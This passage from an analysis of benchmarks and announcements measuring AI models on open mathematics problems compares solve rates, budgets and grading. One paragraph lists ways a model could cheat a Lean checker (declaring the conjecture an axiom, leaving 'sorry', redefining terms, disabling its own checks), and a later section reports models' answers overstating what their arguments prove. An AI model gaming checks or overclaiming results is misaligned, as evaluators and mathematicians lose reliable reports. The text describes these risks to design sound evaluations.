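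Human help is harder to measure. The people behind the announced results are probably good mathematicians, and *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that when they don't publish their prompts, nobody can tell how much their own insight guided the search. Contamination is also a matter of degree, ranging from a model repeating a published proof to a model combining known results in a way that would count as real research if a human did it. Most solutions lie in between, and experts can take a long time to decide where.

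Companies can also inflate the tally without being dishonest. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A company that wants a high tally will do best by running its model on thousands of neglected problems, and its total can then rise much faster than the model's ability.

The record still provides some evidence that OpenAI's 2026 models were stronger than Aletheia. Aletheia's 700 problems must have included numbers 90, 146 and 183, because nobody had solved them yet. Aletheia solved none of the three, and OpenAI's models solved all of them the following year. We can compare the systems on these shared problems because Google disclosed which set Aletheia attempted, though the two companies' harnesses differed and their budgets may have too.

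But the three problems come from a list that records only first solutions. Once Aletheia had solved problem 1051, the problem was no longer open, so a later model's failure to solve it would not be recorded. Every discordant problem on the list (one that one model solved and the other didn't) therefore favors the later model. The sign test assumes that a discordant problem could have favored either model, so it doesn't apply here. A fair comparison would require giving the later model the problems that the earlier one solved, without access to the published solutions.

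### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents them as "a selection of ten results," each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. One result constructed a non-sofic group, a type of algebraic object whose existence had been a central open question. Two of the ten resolved three Erdős problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean.

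OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many problems Astra had attempted, so the ten results don't give a solve rate. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed the omission the same day. The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten, but Willison understood that the company had spent up to $2,000 on each.

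The October 6 release was much larger. OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The company also said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 can be compared with a total (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026; The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the collection in the days after its release, and most of the October figures below come from their *On mass-produced math* (2026).

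| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with results | 10 | 372 |
| Problems attempted | Not disclosed | About 4,000 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | No share given | 63%, plus special cases of another 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | All | 42% |
| Counterexamples | No share given | 21% |
| Reported computing | About $2,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

OpenAI's announcement of the October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, confirms only part of this. It gives the three-hour average and says that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions. It doesn't include the figures of 372 or 4,000, and it refers readers to the online repository for statistics on attempted problems.

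The 372 problems came from about 4,000 attempts, a rate of 9.3%. Some of these results are partial, and counting only the fully solved problems, about 234 of them, lowers the rate to 5.9%. Counting only results with a complete Lean proof lowers it to 3.9%, though this leaves out correct proofs that nobody had formalized yet. Leech and colleagues add that when they wrote, no one had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies by problem. It is small for one of the most important results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

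Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of errors. By October 10 it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722, but they reflect only the errors found in four days, and Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the collection. Some of the papers also depend on one another. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other results from the same release. If one of those is wrong, the total could fall by more than one. Results that depend on one another also provide less evidence about a model than the same number of independent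 results.

Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples. A long computer search can sometimes find a counterexample, so if most of the results had been of this kind, one could suspect that OpenAI had relied mainly on extensive searching. The share seems to be higher in AI-assisted mathematics generally. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected 717 records of named open problems from papers whose writers disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. The writers described 510 problems as fully resolved, and 181 of those (35%) as false.

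Dividing 510 by 717 gives 71%, but this isn't a solve rate and can't be compared with OpenAI's 9.3%, because most failures never enter the data. People who ask a model about an open problem and get nowhere seldom write a paper about it. Jin and colleagues also used a language model to extract the labels from the writers' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics.

### Why 45% and 9.3% are not comparable

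Leech and colleagues call the October rate insanely impressive but note that it is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop would be evidence that OpenAI's models had become much worse only if the two sets of problems were about equally difficult, and the October set consisted of about 4,000 major open problems from most areas of mathematics. In the logistic model with a = 1, an AI model solves 45% of problems that are 0.2 units above its ability and 9.3% of problems 2.3 units above it. A set about two units harder would therefore explain the entire drop even if the AI model had not changed.

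A better model can even have the lower rate. In this invented case, the newer model does better on both easier and harder problems:

| | Easier problems | Harder problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 of 80 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Newer model | 60 of 100 (60%) | 72 of 900 (8%) | 132 of 1,000 (13%) |

The newer model's overall solve rate is less than a third of the older model's because nine-tenths of the problems it was given are hard. This is natural as models improve, since testers give them harder problems.

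The rules for counting may differ too. Counting special cases gives a higher rate than requiring full solutions, as the October figures show. The rate also depends on how long the model may work on each problem. The three hours OpenAI reports is an average over the results, so it leaves out more than 3,600 attempts that produced nothing to publish. If each of those also took three hours, the total would come to about 32 hours of computing per result. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suppose it took far more computing than the others.

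The October release still addresses Tao's complaints better than the August one did. OpenAI reported the approximate number of problems attempted and an average cost, and disclosed that almost all the results came from one prompt each, although it published the prompts for only ten results. Comparing models would require a second model's results on the same 4,000 problems.

### What one famous proof establishes

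The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part one half. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026. The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) dates Scientific American's report of the proof to November 20. The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

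The proof is correct, and mathematicians had looked for one for more than 160 years, so the result is neither a faulty argument nor an earlier solution that they had overlooked. It shows that a model and a mathematician together can settle one of the hardest known problems, which refutes the claim that language models can contribute only to obscure or easy questions.

One solved problem doesn't show how often a model can solve such problems. Tao's template for the general claim about AI's mathematical ability is that some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can accomplish some research tasks with some rate of success. One famous proof shows that the template holds for at least one set of values, but leaves most of those values unknown. If a company gives its model 200 famous problems and the model has a 1% chance of solving each, there is an 87% chance that it solves at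 least one and the company can announce a historic proof. Even success on the first attempt at the first problem doesn't establish a high success rate, because a model with a 5% success rate would achieve this one time in twenty.

For someone comparing models, failed attempts and the division of labor between human and model matter as much as the success, though they hardly matter for mathematics, because a theorem needs proving only once. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Another model might have needed more or less guidance, or might have failed with any amount.

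This proof is hard to compare fairly with OpenAI's October result on the same function. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which had been out of reach but is far weaker than the full hypothesis. Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. By then OpenAI had published its 199-page paper, so anyone who worked on the hypothesis in November could have drawn on it, whereas OpenAI's model had no such paper to consult. The two efforts may also have differed in budget and in human help.

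Someone could still run a fairer test by giving the Riemann hypothesis to older models, whose training data ends before October 2026, without web access and with the same guidance and budget for each. Later models are likely to have seen the proof in training, so for them it is no longer an open problem.

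## Fixed sets of open problems attempted under equal conditions

A fair comparison on open problems needs a list fixed in advance, the same conditions for every model, and a record of failures as well as successes. Epoch AI built two such tests in 2026. OEIS Open has 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom picked from the unsolved problems on his website. In both, the models work without human help, and a computer checks their proofs in Lean.

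### From a conjecture to a verdict

One of the OEIS conjectures, which Felix Fröhlich proposed in 2019, is that 43 is the largest number k that needs at most two different digits in every base from 3 to k − 1. A test on a conjecture like this one has five steps:

1. The testers take a Lean statement of the conjecture and keep a trusted copy.
2. The model receives the statement inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no network connection. There it can compile Lean, run Python and computer algebra, and look up how much of its budget is left.
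3. The model tries to prove the statement or its negation until it succeeds or reaches a limit, either a set amount of money or 72 hours of working time.
4. The text of the proof, and nothing else, goes to a separate container with a clean copy of Lean.
5. A checking program compiles the proof there and confirms that it establishes exactly the trusted statement or its negation.

A Claude model proved Fröhlich's conjecture for about $5. A computation ruled out every k from 44 to 288. For larger k, the proof shows that k has three different digits in at least one of four bases close to its square root.

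The separate container guards against cheating. A model could declare the conjecture to be an axiom, fill a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder "sorry", redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or switch off the checks in its own copy of Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three and requires every definition the statement depends on to match the trusted copy. It then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each logical step.

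The testers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the container it runs in. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare. For OEIS Open, Adamczewski first used an older checker, SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures. Adamczewski then ran all the model's submissions through Comparator, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources. The total fell to 144, which hardly affects a comparison between models.

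Misformalized statements are a bigger danger, because no checker can detect them. One OEIS conjecture is that a sequence matches, after a shift, another sequence in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the model only had to prove that a sequence equals itself, which it did for $3. An AI agent had formalized the OEIS conjectures, and Adamczewski did not review them again. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. *OpenFrontiers*, whose benchmark includes 90 open problems, suspends a problem if Lean accepts a proof of it and reviews the statement, on the presumption that an error there is more likely than new mathematics. That presumption becomes weaker as models solve more open problems.

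Stating each problem as a conjecture to prove or disprove also affects how many problems count as solved. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so FrontierMath Erdős includes three conjectures, one for each number. A proof of any one of them would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could settle three of the 68 conjectures. A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no model could solve them.

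### Scores and budgets

Google's Gemini selected 500 OEIS conjectures from a collection of 2,649, choosing ones that looked interesting and suited to automated proof but were not famous. Eight were later excluded for technical reasons. Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

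With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the 492 problems, eight percentage points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash and four more than GPT-5.5. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about three points, or less if the models tend to solve the same problems. The lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore convincing, but the lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

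Adamczewski tested two newer models only on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 each. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. On the same subset and with the same budget, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36% and 41%, depending on the harness. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so the subset is too small to confirm that the newer models are better. Adamczewski concludes that the newer models are not a qualitative jump. The overlap between solutions supports this conclusion, since Opus 4.8 had already solved 35 of Fable 5's 44 conjectures in an earlier run with a quarter of the budget.

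Fable 5's 14-point lead over Opus 4.8 (44% to 30%) comes partly from its larger budget. Adamczewski estimated that tenfold spending adds about ten points, by counting how many solutions each run had found by the time it had spent a given amount. At that rate, fourfold spending would add about six points, and an older model that trails by four points could catch up with two and a half times the money. The estimate is approximate because the models can see their budget and may work differently under a smaller one. Equal dollar limits also don't equalize the amount of work, since a model whose tokens cost half as much can use twice as many.

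The harness mattered much less here than in some of the earlier comparisons. Adding 476,000 mathematics papers or using a more elaborate harness that could delegate to subagents did not change the scores. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, used a complicated search procedure and solved only 44 of the 492 conjectures. Adamczewski infers from this that models may do better with simple tools than with a prescribed method. But AlphaProof Nexus used a Gemini model two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so part of the difference may come from the models.

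Successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failed attempts used its full $50, the average cost per solved conjecture, including failures, was about $127.

FrontierMath Erdős is far harder. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

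Astra's accidentally larger budget does not explain its two solutions. The testers recalculated the cost of every attempt at Astra's actual prices and counted only solutions that cost at most $300. The two they counted cost $218 and $247. They excluded a third, a disproof of problem 1, because it cost $405. The recalculation could not undo the effect of Astra's budget tool, which still showed about $140 available when Astra had spent $300. With the right figure, Astra might have worked differently, perhaps faster.

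Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small a set's largest number can be if all its subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a graph can need infinitely many colors if its finite parts are almost two-colorable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
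| 126 | How many primes must divide a product of pairwise sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates occur for graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, by several distinct arguments and always for less than $300, so a repeat would probably give the same score of two. Every solution to the other three problems it solved cost more than $300, so the score depends heavily on the testers' spending limit. Spending more did not help with most of the set. Astra attempted 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, and solved none. All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000.

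The other models did not get these extra attempts, so it would be unfair to compare Astra's five solutions with their zeros. A fair comparison gives 2–0, which is weak evidence by the sign test. Astra's repeated attempts do make it likely that it is better at problems 74 and 126, although each rival tried them only once. They can't show how far that advantage extends to other problems.

### Why the two sets rank models differently

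GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were tested on both OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős. They scored between 36% and 44% on OEIS Open at $200 per conjecture, and the newest models look slightly better there than the ones before. All three scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, where only Astra did better.

The number of problems within the models' reach explains most of this. Suppose two models differ by half a unit of ability in the logistic model, with a discrimination of 1. If the weaker one solves 40% of the 492 OEIS conjectures, the stronger one solves 52%, or about 60 more. If the weaker one has a 1% chance of solving each of the 68 Erdős conjectures, the stronger one has a 1.6% chance, and their expected totals are 0.7 and 1.1. In a single run on the Erdős conjectures, the stronger model would solve more than the weaker one only about 46% of the time, the same number about 32% of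 the time, and fewer about 22% of the time.

FrontierMath Erdős can therefore detect only a large improvement on hard problems, such as Astra's on problems 74 and 126. OEIS Open can detect a smaller improvement, but mostly on neglected questions, and a model might get better at those without getting closer to solving a famous one. The published OEIS results do not include Astra, so they do not show whether it would lead as clearly on easier problems as it does on the Erdős problems.

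The two tests also measure somewhat different skills. The OEIS conjectures mostly concern whole numbers and elementary operations on them, which are easy to express in Lean. The Erdős problems cover graph theory, geometry and the distribution of primes, where a proof is more likely to need results that Lean's library lacks.

### The cost of formalization

The proof about unit distances takes 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. To write that much in 72 hours, a model would have to produce almost five lines a second. Under the rules of FrontierMath Erdős, a model that found the 18-page argument in its first hour would almost certainly still score zero on the problem. To score, it would have to find a proof that avoided the deep theorem missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of formalized mathematics.

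The burden varies from problem to problem, which favors proofs with elementary prerequisites. Bloom and Adamczewski describe Astra's argument on problem 74 as elementary, and its disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra to construct a sequence of matrices. We would expect proofs like these to pass a Lean test, though two examples are weak evidence. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean proof, so a test that accepted only Lean proofs would have excluded more than half of the results at that point.

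Formalization can also distort comparisons between generations. A newer model that writes Lean better but is no better at finding proofs will score higher than its predecessor. We can't tell from the four zeros on FrontierMath Erdős whether those models lacked a proof or failed to formalize one. Mathematicians could find out by reading the failed attempts, but that would require the expert labor that Lean was supposed to save. Mathlib also keeps growing, which can make the same problem easier to formalize later. To compare a new model with an old score, testers need to use the old version of the library.

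The checker accepts only a proof of a conjecture or of its negation, so some valuable results get no credit even when a model formalizes them. For example, a model might prove that an OEIS conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Mathematicians would often consider such a proof the definitive result on the OEIS conjecture.

### How a fixed set ages

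A set of open problems becomes less useful for comparing models as people and models solve them. All 68 Erdős conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* were open in August 2026. By October 29, 17 of them had solutions, according to the benchmark's page. Epoch AI's attempts had produced five by the start of September, and OpenAI's October release settled many others at once. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so they could not have learned any of the solutions in training.

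Epoch AI plans to filter out the solved problems for later models, whose training data may include the solutions. If it discarded all 17, 51 would remain. Astra and every other model whose solutions are public would score zero on those 51, because Epoch AI would have removed every problem with a published solution. A later model therefore could not score lower than Astra.

Suppose a successor to Astra could solve ten of the original 68 conjectures without having seen any solutions, while Astra solved two. The successor would lead by 12 percentage points. If seven of its ten were among the 17 discarded problems, it would solve three of the remaining 51 and Astra none, and its lead would shrink to six points. The filter leaves the successor ahead but changes the size of its lead, which could also grow with other numbers. If the successor were actually weaker than Astra, the remaining problems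 would not show it, because the filter removed the ones on which Astra could have beaten it.

OEIS Open has the same weakness, since Epoch AI has put the accepted proofs online. Anyone can check the results, but the solved problems are no longer a fair test of later models. Because the set is larger, however, it will remain useful for longer. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 solved 153 of the conjectures between them, which leaves up to 339 for later models.

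The discarded problems still have some use. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is probably weaker, because any contamination would only have helped it. Its successes on these problems are uninformative because the solutions have been published. On the remaining problems, its successes are informative, but its failures are of little use for comparing it with earlier models, which also failed. Problems 74 and 126 are the best to keep for detecting a weaker model because Astra solved them every time. A failure on problem 548, which Astra solved once in three attempts, would be much weaker evidence.

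Models whose training data ends before August 2026 don't have this problem. Testers can keep comparing them on all 68 conjectures, with larger budgets or more attempts, as long as the companies still offer the models and the testers block their internet access.

### Access to published solutions

*OpenFrontiers* shows how much a published solution can change a benchmark's scores. Seven models had three hours for each of 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, and they had to write their proofs in Lean. In one condition, the models could look up nothing. In another, they could search papers and websites as they stood before January 6, 2026, when none of the solutions existed. In a third, they could search the live web.

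The testers also varied what happened when a model stopped early. In the first version, the session ended. In the second, the harness sent the model the remaining time and resumed the session. It repeated this until the model had a proof that passed a preliminary check, the time ran out or the model stopped making progress. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 40.

| Model | No lookup, ended | No lookup, resumed | Live web, ended | Live web, resumed |
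|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with the live web, the model had fetched a page with a solution. Erdős problem 152 is typical. A Google DeepMind system had solved it, and the Lean proof had been public since April. No model solved it in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with the live web succeeded, each after the model had opened the problem's page or discussion thread. Finding the solution helped, but searching the older literature that led up to it gave no consistent benefit, much as the 476,000 papers had not helped on OEIS Open.

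The failures on problem 152 also suggest that a solution in the training data helps less than one on the web. Several models have training data that runs to June or later and may have seen the April proof, yet none could reproduce it. To guard against contamination, the testers calculated a second score for each model that leaves out problems solved before the model's training data ends and problems solved by an AI system from the same company. Without lookup and with resumed sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of its 15 eligible problems and 3 of the 25 excluded ones, so contamination does not seem to have raised its score, though the eligible problems may have been easier. The second scores are hard to compare across models because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 30 eligible problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 5.

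Without lookup, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for last place when sessions ended early but came second when they were resumed. It and the GPT models had usually stopped within minutes, although they had three hours. Equal budgets make a comparison fair only if the models use them, and the ranking without resumed sessions partly reflects how readily each model stops. Even the ranking with resumed sessions rests on very few problems. All 53 successes without the live web, across both versions, came from eight problems, and 44 of them came from three problems that humans had solved with short constructions.

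### AI judges in place of Lean

Testers can avoid formalization by having AI models grade ordinary proofs. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) gave seven models 82 unsolved problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. Four of the seven models also served as judges, each grading every answer independently. The table gives the number of answers that each judge accepted as a full solution.

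| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

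All four judges ranked Astra first, which agrees with the FrontierMath Erdős results. The order of the other models depends on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol is the judge, it beats Qwen3.8-Max by 7 to 2, but it loses to Qwen3.8-Max under the other three judges. GPT-5.6 Sol rated both OpenAI models higher, and the other five models lower, than any other judge did. It may favor answers that resemble its own, or it may detect errors that the other judges miss, but experts would have to check the answers to determine which.

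The judges disagreed far more than the Lean checkers did. Of the 15 answers by Astra that at least one judge accepted, all four accepted only eight. On OEIS Open, SafeVerify and Comparator disagreed about seven of the 149 conjectures for which at least one of them accepted a solution by Opus 4.8. The choice of judge affects whether Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be statistically significant. By the counts of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, Astra leads 9 to 5, which can't be significant no matter how many problems both models solved, but the lead could be significant by the other two judges' counts. Li and colleagues warn that even when the judges all agree, they may be making the same errors, and call for independent experts to review the answers.

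Astra's lead is also weaker evidence about mathematics than the averages suggest. By Qwen3.8-Max's grading, Astra solved eight physics problems but only one of the 46 mathematics problems, and no other model solved any in mathematics. Many of the mathematics problems were broad, long-standing conjectures, whereas the physics problems often required extending a known construction.

AI judges can give credit for partial progress, which a Lean checker cannot, and counting it changes the ranking again. The judges credited Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max with a solution or substantial progress in about 74% of reviews, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had more full solutions. These grades depend more on the judge's discretion than a verdict of "solved" does. The judges also recorded when an answer claimed more than its argument supported. They found this in at most 10% of Astra's answers, but in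 40% to 73% of Kimi-K3's, depending on the judge. Such an answer can mislead someone reading ordinary prose, but a Lean proof with a missing step would not compile.

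## New batches of research problems whose proofs are unpublished

First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are still unpublished. It responds to the same concerns as *FrontierMath Erdős* with a different design. The organizers publish the problems and solutions after each round, so every round needs ten new problems. There were three rounds in 2026.

### How the rounds worked

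| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Not controlled | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Grading | Informal discussion online | Four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected | Scores from −1 to 1 |

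The February round was an experiment that the organizers did not grade, so it produced no scores to compare with later ones. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts to present, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

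In June the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had to solve them without further contact. It could use unlimited tokens but call only publicly available models. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, notes that this rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The scores therefore reflect what was available to mathematicians at the time, and the companies may have had better systems in-house. Their internal efforts had done far better than their public models in February, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

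The June contributors promised to discuss their problems only with AI systems whose providers kept no record of the conversation. Under that condition, they tried each candidate problem on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose. An expert also refereed each human proof.

Referees then graded the AI solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When a proof contained an error, Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. If so, the revision counted as minor. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written. An editorial board combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict.

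For October, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Wrong solutions could now score below zero, while submitting nothing for a problem scored zero. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting a proof that has probability q of being right yields 2q − 1 on average. A system therefore maximizes its expected score by withholding any proof that is more likely wrong than right, even though some of those proofs would have passed.

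### June's best score

| System in June | Main base model | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Accounts of the best June score differ. Castelvecchi reports six, and Scientific American reports six or seven. In its October press release, First Proof (2026) says ProofCouncil's new score of nine was two more than in the previous round, which implies seven.

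The editorial verdicts show that ProofCouncil scored six, passing on problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Jenne and colleagues correctly describe seven as the number of problems that at least one system solved. The seventh was problem 6, which both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness solved. Scientific American attributes the uncertainty to solutions on the border of needing only minor revisions, but the published summaries mention no ProofCouncil solution on which referees disagreed about whether it should pass.

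ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved the problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved problem 6 on a separate retry. Seven is therefore a reasonable guess at what ProofCouncil would have scored without the errors, and the score in the press release may include that problem. Counting only the actual verdicts, ProofCouncil improved by three problems between June and October, rather than the two that crediting it with problem 6 would give.

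One of the six passing answers was incomplete. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and found counterexamples for almost every p above one third. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A failure on this problem would have been harder to interpret than a failure on the others, because the contributors had not fully solved it either.

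### What ProofCouncil adds to its base model

ProofCouncil is a harness that passes a proof back and forth between an author and a critic. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe the version that ran in June, in which GPT-5.5 Pro played both parts:

1. The author writes a proof, along with notes on ideas that failed.
2. The critic looks for gaps and errors, and the author revises the proof. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the harness replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds.
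3. When stuck, the author can put a question to a council of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or ask another agent to run a computation.
4. Once the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic that has seen none of the discussion examines it. The harness returns the proof as a solution only if this critic accepts it too.

On problem 10, the regular critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, but the fresh critic rejected them all, and the human referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. However, a critic accepted a faulty proof of problem 8, and the critics never accepted the solution to problem 3 that the referees passed. The harness often got stuck repairing the same step when it needed a different approach.

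Schmitt and colleagues had prepared by running ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich. The researchers sent back reviews of 21 solutions. They judged five complete, two promising but not fully checked, and eight useful partial progress. Four made little progress, and two solved an easier problem than the one the researcher had meant. The critic is unlikely to catch the last kind of mistake because it reads the question the same way as the solution's author.

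ProofCouncil made submissions for nine of the June problems and solved six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of those six and none of the other three. The difference is not statistically significant (sign test, p = 0.5), and ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much per problem. The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost 41 times as much.

| System in October | Base models | Correct |
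|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these scores from First Proof's October report. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. A sign test on this 3–1 result gives p = 0.625, so these ten problems do not show that the harness improved on the plain model. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and Astra cost $36. Astra could have been run on the whole batch 52 times for the price of one ProofCouncil run, but someone would then have had to pick out the correct proofs.

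A harness can also do worse than its base model. MerLean used Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Its score partly reflects the new scoring rule, since submitting all ten could not have lowered it under the June rules.

### The open-weight entrant

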